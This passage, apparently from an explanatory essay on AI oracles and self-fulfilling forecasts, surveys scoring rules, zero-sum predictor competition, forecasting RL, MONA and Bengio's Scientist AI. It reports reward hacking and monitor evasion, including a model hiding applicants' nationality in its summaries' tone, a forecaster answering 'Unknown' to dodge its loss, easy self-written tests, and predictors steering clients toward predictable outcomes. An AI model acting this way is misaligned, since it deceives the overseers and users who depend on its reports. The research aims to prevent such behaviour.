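So for a yes-or-no question, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome can get almost honest answers. But the exponential rule penalizes some lies far more than others. With K = 100, a forecaster who believes the probability is two thirds loses about 17 million times as much expected score by lying as one who believes it is one half and tells a lie of the same size. A client could hardly pay a human expert that way, and an AI trained on such a rule might learn very little about forecasting events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

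The remedy fails with three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength. When the influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to that strength.

The reason is the shape of the bowl that replaces the curve when there are three outcomes. The oracle gains by moving the probabilities uphill, and in some worlds the lie that does this is a step sideways, along a contour line. To penalize sideways lies heavily, the bowl has to bend sharply in that direction relative to its steepness, so its contour lines must curve tightly. Tightly curved contour lines form small loops, and small loops around a single lowest point can't fill the whole triangle of possible forecasts.

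To find out how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes, in which the probabilities depended linearly on the report. They abandoned 52 that took too long to solve. In the other 948, the best report under the quadratic rule differed from the probabilities it led to by an average distance of 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was more than 0.138. The location of the fixed point had a larger but less reliable effect on these errors than the strength of the influence. Real audiences may react much less strongly or much less smoothly than these random worlds, so the averages are only a rough guide to an actual oracle's errors.

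### Predictors that do not steer

The oracle gives a false report about the concert because it accounts for how its report changes the probability. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers systems that ignore this effect. A stop-gradient makes machine-learning software treat a quantity, here the probability of the event, as a constant when calculating how to adjust a network.

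If the calculation holds the probability constant, the slope of the expected quadratic loss is 2(r − p(r)). This slope is 0.4 at a report of 1, so training lowers the report, and zero at 0.6, where training does not change it. If the calculation includes the oracle's influence on the probability, the slope is −0.1 everywhere, and training raises the report until it reaches 1.

Ordinary training on one forecast at a time works in the first way, much as the mathematician in Demski's 2019 story described. It leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions.

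Other methods reintroduce influence over the outcome. A system that tries various reports and records its average loss for each will record a lower loss for reporting 1 (0.20) than for reporting 0.6 (0.24). Designers who try many training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss may also select a method that produces forecasts that steer outcomes. A network that never influenced anything in training may still learn some other objective and pursue it when it can.

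Treutlein and Hudson also show how to measure performance without rewarding influence. Suppose the oracle always reports 1, and a rival privately forecasts the same concerts. The concerts sell out 80% of the time, so the rival can report 0.8 and lose 0.16 on average, while the oracle loses 0.20. The oracle's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best such rival, is 0.04 per concert. Only an oracle whose forecasts become accurate can bring its average regret down to zero. If the designers instead compare the oracle with how the rival would have done had the agency published its forecasts, 1 is again the best report.

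The price in a prediction market also ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small weight in the market, because no one can then move the outcome much.

### Which fixed point

When there are several fixed points, honesty does not determine which one the oracle will report. Oesterheld and colleagues put numbers on their example of the newspaper and the bank run. If the newspaper's AI publishes r, the probability of a run is

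p(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the AI starts with a forecast of 0.59 and keeps replacing it with the probability that the last forecast led to. The forecast will drift down to 0.1, and the bank will probably survive. If the AI starts at 0.61, the forecast will drift up to 0.9, and the bank will probably fail. The forecast eventually becomes accurate in both cases, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

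Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to an oracle that chooses its forecast, because that choice would serve a goal that people may not share. An oracle that minimised its expected quadratic loss would announce that a run was certain. The probability of a run would then rise to 0.946, giving the oracle an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9.

Even if restricted to fixed points, such an oracle would still favour some over others. Symmetric rules like Brier's favour the fixed points furthest from one half. The rule that comes from the curve r², which Armstrong used in 2016, favours whichever fixed point makes the event most likely. A reader of the first forum post asked whether some rule could give an honest oracle the same expected score at every probability. No strictly proper rule can do this for a single oracle, because an honest oracle's expected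 score is the height of the curve that defines the rule, and a flat curve gives no strict incentive for honesty.

Boeken and colleagues found a way around this for some questions by scoring the forecast with an unbiased estimate of its squared distance from the true probability. Suppose the agency publishes one forecast, r, for two concerts, and each then sells out independently with probability p(r). If the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) has an average of (r − p(r))². This average has no term for the uncertainty of the outcomes, so the oracle's average penalty is 0 for reporting 0.6 and 0.04 for reporting 1. The product can't be used for the bank, because there is only one outcome to observe.

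An accurate forecast can still do harm. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts she will die, the forecast can cause the death that makes it correct. Boeken cites medical research that makes this point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated in a very demanding sense, after allowing for its own influence, and still have the worst possible expected loss. Suppose again that an event's probability becomes whatever the oracle forecasts. A forecast of 0.5 is then perfectly accurate but has the highest expected quadratic loss of any forecast. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for equilibria itself and argues that institutions should respond continually to the effects of their predictions.

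### Selling shares in a decision

Often a forecast affects the outcome only by leading someone to choose an action. Savage had suggested paying an adviser who makes such forecasts with a share of the business. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what other payments would keep the adviser honest. In their model, the adviser recommends an action and predicts its outcome, the client follows the recommendation, and the payment depends on the prediction and the actual outcome.

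Suppose a firm can choose project X, which will certainly earn $1 million, or project Y, which is equally likely to earn $4 million or nothing. Y earns more on average, but an honest forecast gives the expert a quadratic loss of 0 for X and 0.25 for Y, so she recommends X.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a proper rule can strictly reward the expert for honesty only about which action is best for the client and what its expected value is. If a rule also rewarded her for getting the details of the outcome right, she would have a reason to recommend actions with predictable outcomes.

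Suppose two actions have the same expected value, but the rule pays an honest expert more for recommending the first. If the second then became slightly more valuable, she would still recommend the first, even though it was now the worse choice. To prevent this, the payment for an honest report can depend only on the expected value. The convex curve is therefore flat among predictions with the same expected value, and a ruler that touches the middle of a flat stretch from below must lie along it. This means that false details do not change the payment the expert expects, as long as they leave the expected value the same. She could say that Y is equally likely to earn nothing, $2 million or $4 million, and expect the same payment as for telling the truth.

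They also showed that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Suppose the firm sells her percentage points of its profit, at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily by $10,000 per point. If she expects Y to earn $2 million, each point is worth $20,000 to her, so she buys two. She pays $20,000 in total for shares she expects to be worth $40,000, a gain of $20,000. If she recommended X, she would buy one point and gain only $5,000. She therefore recommends Y, and the firm can infer how much she expects Y to earn from the number of points she buys.

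Selling shares at a rising price repairs the main weakness in Savage's idea. His geologist had a fixed share, so once the company had decided to drill, he had no reason to distinguish a 30% chance of oil from a 90% chance. If the price rises, he buys more when he thinks oil is more likely. The amount he buys reveals the probability he gives to success when the well can only succeed or fail, but only the average profit he expects when it could be dry, modest or huge.

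Oesterheld and Conitzer found that when a client consults several experts, in general no expert may profit when the project fails, so she can't let any of them bet against it. She also can't pay an expert more because his evidence changed her mind.

An oracle paid in shares would benefit if the project succeeded, and someone would have to measure that success. Hudson objects that people's values are often hard to specify. The outcome might also change those values, or make people unable to report them honestly. An oracle optimizing only for its rating might then recommend an action that led people to give a false rating.

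### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's own proposal, posted in December 2024, avoids rewarding predictors for good outcomes. The client asks at least two predictors what would happen under each possible action, chooses an action and observes the result. With two predictors, each receives its own score under a proper rule minus the other's score, so one gains exactly what the other loses.

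In the earlier example, a company chooses between product A, with a 50% chance of success, and product B, with a 10% chance. A single expert scored by quadratic loss would steer it towards B. If there are two honest predictors and each one's score is reduced by the other's, both expect a net score of zero whichever product the company launches, so neither has a reason to influence the choice. No strictly proper rule applied to a single expert could make the expected score for honest prediction the same whatever the probabilities.

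The client also needs a rule for handling disagreement. Hudson's main theorem assumes that, for each action, she believes the prediction she likes best. If one predictor says that A has no chance and the other honestly says 50%, the company launches A. The first expects to lose 0.50 and the second 0.25, so the first expects to end up 0.25 behind by lying. If both say that A has no chance, the company launches B, but either could gain 0.25 by telling the truth about A instead. If one falsely says that B has a 60% chance, the company launches B, and the liar again expects to end up 0.25 behind an honest rival.

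Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no predictor could do better by changing only its own, the client takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. Othman and Sandholm had proved that this was impossible with one predictor and a symmetric rule, which treats all outcomes alike. Hudson also proved that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. If the client has fairly ordinary preferences and two predictors, she can average their predictions instead of believing the better one.

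The client has to describe her actions in enough detail, because predictions can still influence whatever she leaves out. In an earlier forum post, *Conditional prediction with zero-sum training*, Hudson and Treutlein imagine someone who asks how much she would enjoy a pizza or a hamburger but doesn't name a restaurant. The predictions can then influence which restaurant she goes to. Listing every restaurant and dish would take too long, but she can split the options into two halves, compare them, keep the better half and repeat. This finds the best of a million options in about 20 comparisons. Hudson later showed that she needs only a fixed number of comparisons if she first asks a predictor which option she will end up choosing.

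### The experiments and the missing proof

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated client usually chose the actions that seemed best given the predictions. Hudson deliberately used a training method that accounted for the predictors' effect on the client's choice.

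Without competition, the predictors became very accurate about the actions the client chose, because they steered the client towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the client's results both kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train manipulation out of predictors that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate, and left the client better off. Competition against an identical copy did no better than removing the incentive. The experiments support the theorem in a setting where manipulation is certain to be rewarded, but they don't measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

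The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows nothing and predicts 50% for everything, its quadratic loss is always 0.25. Subtracting its score then no longer cancels a better-informed rival's gain from steering the client towards predictable actions. Hudson suggests that this matters less when both predictions come from the same model, and the second experiment gives this some support. But two copies that reasoned identically would always tie at zero, so they would score no better by telling the truth than by telling the same lie. The abstract of the version that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, listed as Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules: Competition Between Agents Avoids Performative Prediction*, makes the same main claims.

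In the discussion of the earlier post, Oesterheld proposed dividing the work between two predictors instead. One recommends an action and is paid in proportion to how well things turn out. The other forecasts the result of that action under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Both have a reason to be honest even if they know different things. The reply was that Hudson's method never requires the client to put a value on the outcome in order to pay a predictor. Oesterheld answered that the client would instead have to compare enormous predictions of possible futures. He said this might be harder than judging one real outcome and would encourage the predictors to find futures that merely looked good. He conceded that competition works for a wider range of preferences than his own scheme.

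### Conditional and counterfactual answers

The forum post describes conditional prediction as a generalization of the counterfactual oracle, because the client can include ignoring the forecast among the actions they ask about. The two designs still suit different questions.

If a dam has a 30% chance of failing when engineers leave it alone and a 1% chance when they repair it, Armstrong's oracle reports 30%, but it must occasionally leave the engineers without a warning. The engineers can read every answer from Hudson's two predictors. They repair the dam, and both predictors have a strict incentive to report 1% for that choice.

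The predictions for leaving the dam alone are less reliable, since nobody tests them. If both predictors put the risk at 80%, one could score better by saying just under 1%. The engineers would then leave the dam alone, and the new prediction, though badly wrong, would be closer to the true 30% than the rival's. Neither predictor could gain in this way if both said 5%, or any other shared figure from just over 1% to about 59%. Oesterheld made a similar point about someone choosing between ice cream and mud, where a predictor would put little effort into working out what eating the mud would be like.

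Hudson's client can get strict honesty about more than one action by choosing partly at random. She can limit the random choice to actions she would accept if she knew the truth, which Chen and Kash's rule does not allow. Those actions would probably not include leaving a dangerous dam alone, so the engineers would still have no guarantee of hearing 30%.

A central bank could ask Hudson's predictors what inflation will be if it raises interest rates and if it holds them, and use the answers to choose. Armstrong's oracle cannot answer this unless the bank would make the same decision without reading its forecast. But Hudson's theorem assumes that the probabilities are fixed once the bank has chosen. If the predictions become public and shops raise their prices in response, the predictors are again influencing the inflation they predict.

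## Predictors trained on scores, 2022–2026

Hudson's predictors were small networks in an artificial world, but AI companies had meanwhile trained far larger ones on a strictly proper scoring rule. A large language model learns mostly through pretraining, in which it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in an existing document. Its loss, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is the fee Good proposed for advisers with the sign reversed.

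Pretraining meets the conditions for honest forecasting better than most oracle designs do. The text already exists, so a prediction can't change it, and the correct next token is on file. Nor can a bad prediction make later ones easier, because the model always continues from the real text, whatever it has just predicted. (Training does adjust the network's calculations at one word to help with later words, but the probabilities it states have no such effect.)

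However, the rule rewards honest predictions of what people write, even when what they write is false. Suppose a document asks about a popular myth, and 70% of writers answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, while a model that gives "no" a probability of 90% has an expected loss of 2.37 bits.

The no-influence condition also lapses once people use the model to write replies, because the software picks each token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text from which the model predicts the next one. A model with the goal of a low total loss could then steer towards dull, repetitive text that is easy to predict. In 2022 some writers on AI safety argued that this was unlikely, because pretraining never grades the consequences of the model's output. They called such models simulators and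 compared them to the laws of physics, which govern a chess player but have no goal of winning. On their view, a model can likewise write a schemer's words without sharing the schemer's goals.

Others doubted that simulation describes how these models work. A writer can multiply two large primes and write the product before the factors. To predict the factors, a model would have to factor the product, which the writer never had to do. Achieving low log loss can therefore require powerful problem-solving, and the loss does not specify what goals, if any, that problem-solving serves.

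In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list many things a pretrained model might be, including a collection of rules of thumb, an agent that minimises its loss and a deceptive agent seeking power. They warn that knowing only that a model was trained on prediction isn't enough to use it safely for anything. Their proposals assume a myopic predictor, which they think training is more likely to produce than most systems with other goals, because prediction is a simple objective.

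Users would have to choose their questions carefully even with that predictor. It predicts observations, so if a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the security camera, the predictor will correctly predict an image of the diamond. If someone asks for a research article from 2040 and the predictor assigns a 20% chance to a hostile AI having written it, a sample drawn from that prediction will be the hostile AI's article one time in five.

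### Paying language models for forecasts

Researchers can also ask a language model for the probability of an event and score the answer against what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model this way. The model reads a question and states one probability, and its reward is minus the squared error.

Sometimes the model gave no usable probability. One scheme scored this −1, the same as complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Another scored it −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5 regardless of the outcome. Neither scheme rewards unusable answers over honest forecasts, since an honest forecast never has an expected loss above 0.25. If the penalty had been only 0.1, an unusable answer would have had a better expected score than an honest forecast whenever the model's probability estimate was between about 0.11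 and 0.89.

Dodging did become a problem when models had to name an answer as well as state their confidence in it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that a model rewarded only with a Brier score answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples. Under that score, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.09, while "Unknown" has none. The model can therefore avoid the loss by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong, much as an expert can steer a company towards the product whose outcome is easier to predict. With a bonus for being right, as in Othman and Sandholm's version of the rule, the same guess earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown".

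Adding a point for each correct answer cut the "Unknown" replies to about 4% and improved accuracy, while the Brier score on held-out questions stayed the same. The rule stays proper because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

The logarithmic rule also needs modifying. Programmers put a floor under the probability to avoid infinite penalties, and *AlphaBet* notes that the resulting rule is no longer exactly proper. If the floor is 1%, the program treats any lower probability as 1%. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 2% then expects to score −0.098 if she reports 2% and −0.092 if she reports zero, so she does better by reporting zero.

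*AlphaBet* trains agents to forecast an event on several dates before it happens, and rewards the total score. It proves that, under its assumptions, even agents that aren't myopic get the best total by reporting on each date the probability supported by the documents available by then. The training questions concern events that are already over, so no forecast can change the outcome or make a later forecast easier. For the same reason, honesty during training is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if its forecasts did have effects.

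*FutureWorld* (2026) moves closer to real use by training an agent on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The agent searches the web, states a probability, and receives a reward once the event has resolved. The researchers trained it for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and reported gains over the period. Live questions satisfy the no-influence condition only if the forecasts stay private and the agent can do nothing except search. An agent that could post on the websites it reads might influence some of the events.

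These experiments show that proper scoring rules can train useful forecasters. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one 14-billion-parameter model matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the rule. The survey recommends comparing training on a proper score with correcting a model's probabilities afterwards, using equal data and computing power.

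### Short-sighted training put to the test

Ngo and Hubinger had warned that training a system one step at a time might not make it short-sighted, and Krueger and his colleagues had found that some training methods undid short-sightedness in small learners. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested one-step training on language models at Google DeepMind.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it, but MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) gives each step credit only for its own reward. In the storm and ferry example, this means setting the weight w on tomorrow's loss to zero. An overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how useful the step will be later, so that the system can still carry out long tasks. The system can then learn plans the overseer thinks are good, but gets no reward for a plan whose benefits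 the overseer can't foresee.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

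Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same income and expenses with more suspicion when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English". The monitor imposed almost no penalties, and the decisions scored higher than they could have without knowledge of nationality. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to performance, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they assigned credit for them.

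In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on good tests it had never seen.

The overseer's estimates don't have to be perfect. In a simple grid world, agents with a long horizon learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice. Fully short-sighted agents didn't, but they completed the intended task less reliably when the researchers added noise to the estimates. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without cheating.

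The loss of good plans that people can't recognise in advance is harder to measure. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, top players at first mistook a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the danger it guards against is still limited.

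In one variation especially relevant to oracles, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of a loan summary with the result of a decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary. The summariser still received credit only for its own step, but it went back to hiding the nationality because a summary that influenced the frozen model now received a higher reward. Demski had pointed out this gap in myopia in 2019. It would also affect an oracle trained by rewarding whichever published forecasts scored best.

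MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user, or remove habits that a model acquired elsewhere. The experiments with language models had just two steps, so they don't show how well the method would work against plans that unfold over weeks.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

The current proposal closest to an oracle comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing the design. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and available actions, and they hope to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

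*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument. The predictor receives a statement and gives the probability that it is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with a broad set of hypotheses and updating them on a fixed body of data. The training loss must be zero if the predictor matches this posterior on every statement, and positive otherwise.

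A strictly proper scoring rule likewise has a single best report, but it usually needs an outcome to score that report against. The Scientist AI's data are complete before training starts, and nothing that happens because of its forecasts can affect its loss. The designers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be, since that would favour versions that influence events.

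The design also addresses the problem of popular myths. Its data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, rather than including the claim without attribution. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true, so users could ask about the claim itself rather than what people say. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that labels the data must do, but have not yet provided a finished one.

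In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested a method similar to Armstrong's for dealing with self-fulfilling forecasts. The AI could make predictions for an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect. Critics objected that those predictions would be wrong about the real world.

The 2026 version takes the effect of publication into account. A separate program, called the scaffold, asks the predictor how likely an event would be if it published the forecast q, and looks for a q that matches the answer:

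q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the predictor, y is the event, x is the background information, and "do" means that the forecast is treated as an action taken from outside. If publishing a forecast q makes the chance that a concert sells out 0.3 + 0.5q, the scaffold publishes 0.6, because the chance is then also 0.6. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The scaffold chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect, and could pick 0.1 as the safest. If no forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it, the scaffold can publish one with nearly the smallest mismatch. With this scaffold, the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts no longer depends on where training started, because it follows rules that somebody has to write.

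*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes an oracle that avoids that choice by answering with a set of values, which shrinks to a single number when the forecast doesn't affect the event. One variant treats all the self-fulfilling values equally. In the bank example, the newspaper would learn from such an answer that its own forecast might determine what happened, but it would still have to decide what to print.

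### Accurate steering

A predictor can be accurate and still steer the outcome it predicts. Bengio and colleagues show this with a counter that moves up or down one step at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for a step up, that becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, and the predictor could push the counter either way by its choice of forecast.

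Bengio and colleagues therefore want training to treat alike any futures that were equally likely beforehand. In the example, a predictor that treats up and down fully symmetrically and announces 75% when the counter is at −3 must announce 25% when it is at 3. It can't drive the counter to 5 from every starting point, because that would require high forecasts at both −3 and 3. It could still drive the counter to zero, because that means pushing it up from below and down from above. They acknowledge this gap, and also that the requirement is strong and hard to check by observing a system's behaviour.

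Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm too far, even though a guardrail checks each answer first. The guardrail is the predictor itself, used to estimate the harm an answer might do, and the system withholds any answer that looks too risky. The theorem states that

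chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss among randomly initialised predictors. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would need many false reassurances that fitted together, and random errors seldom do. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But errors in a trained network can share a cause. If a predictor learned to rely on one misleading kind of source, it might underestimate the same danger in thousands of answers. C would be larger if training tended to favour such predictors, so how reassuring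 the theorem is depends on the informal argument that C is small.

### Objections and uses

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* drew objections similar to those Yudkowsky raised in 2008. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail might block that answer, but only if its designers had specified the relevant harm and the predictor recognised it. The post also expresses doubt that a system can learn what causes what without doing experiments. A commenter replied that it could make some progress by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

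Forecasts might also have influence through training data. LawZero's rules allow a later training run to include records of what happened after earlier forecasts. Nothing in either run rewards influence, but the later predictor would learn from a world that the earlier one had helped to shape. The safety argument covers a single predictor. It does not address whether several would be safe together, nor does it cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes.

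Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might contain a goal that its stated reasoning doesn't reveal. They argue that such a goal would have to show up in the network's explanations or cause a pattern of errors, which the training loss would penalise. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but recommends partly independent checks around the predictor, so that safety doesn't depend on one model's estimates.

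LawZero intends to use its predictor first to check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of various harms, and software would block the action if the risk was too high. The predictor would need to model the agent well enough not to be deceived, which may be difficult if the agent is more capable than the predictor.

Bengio has also begun to design an agent based on the predictor. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that the predictor could estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve a user's goal safely, and the agent could use those estimates to choose what to do. He believes similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the theorem published that summer covers only the predictor. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, and a full-scale model would cost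 billions.
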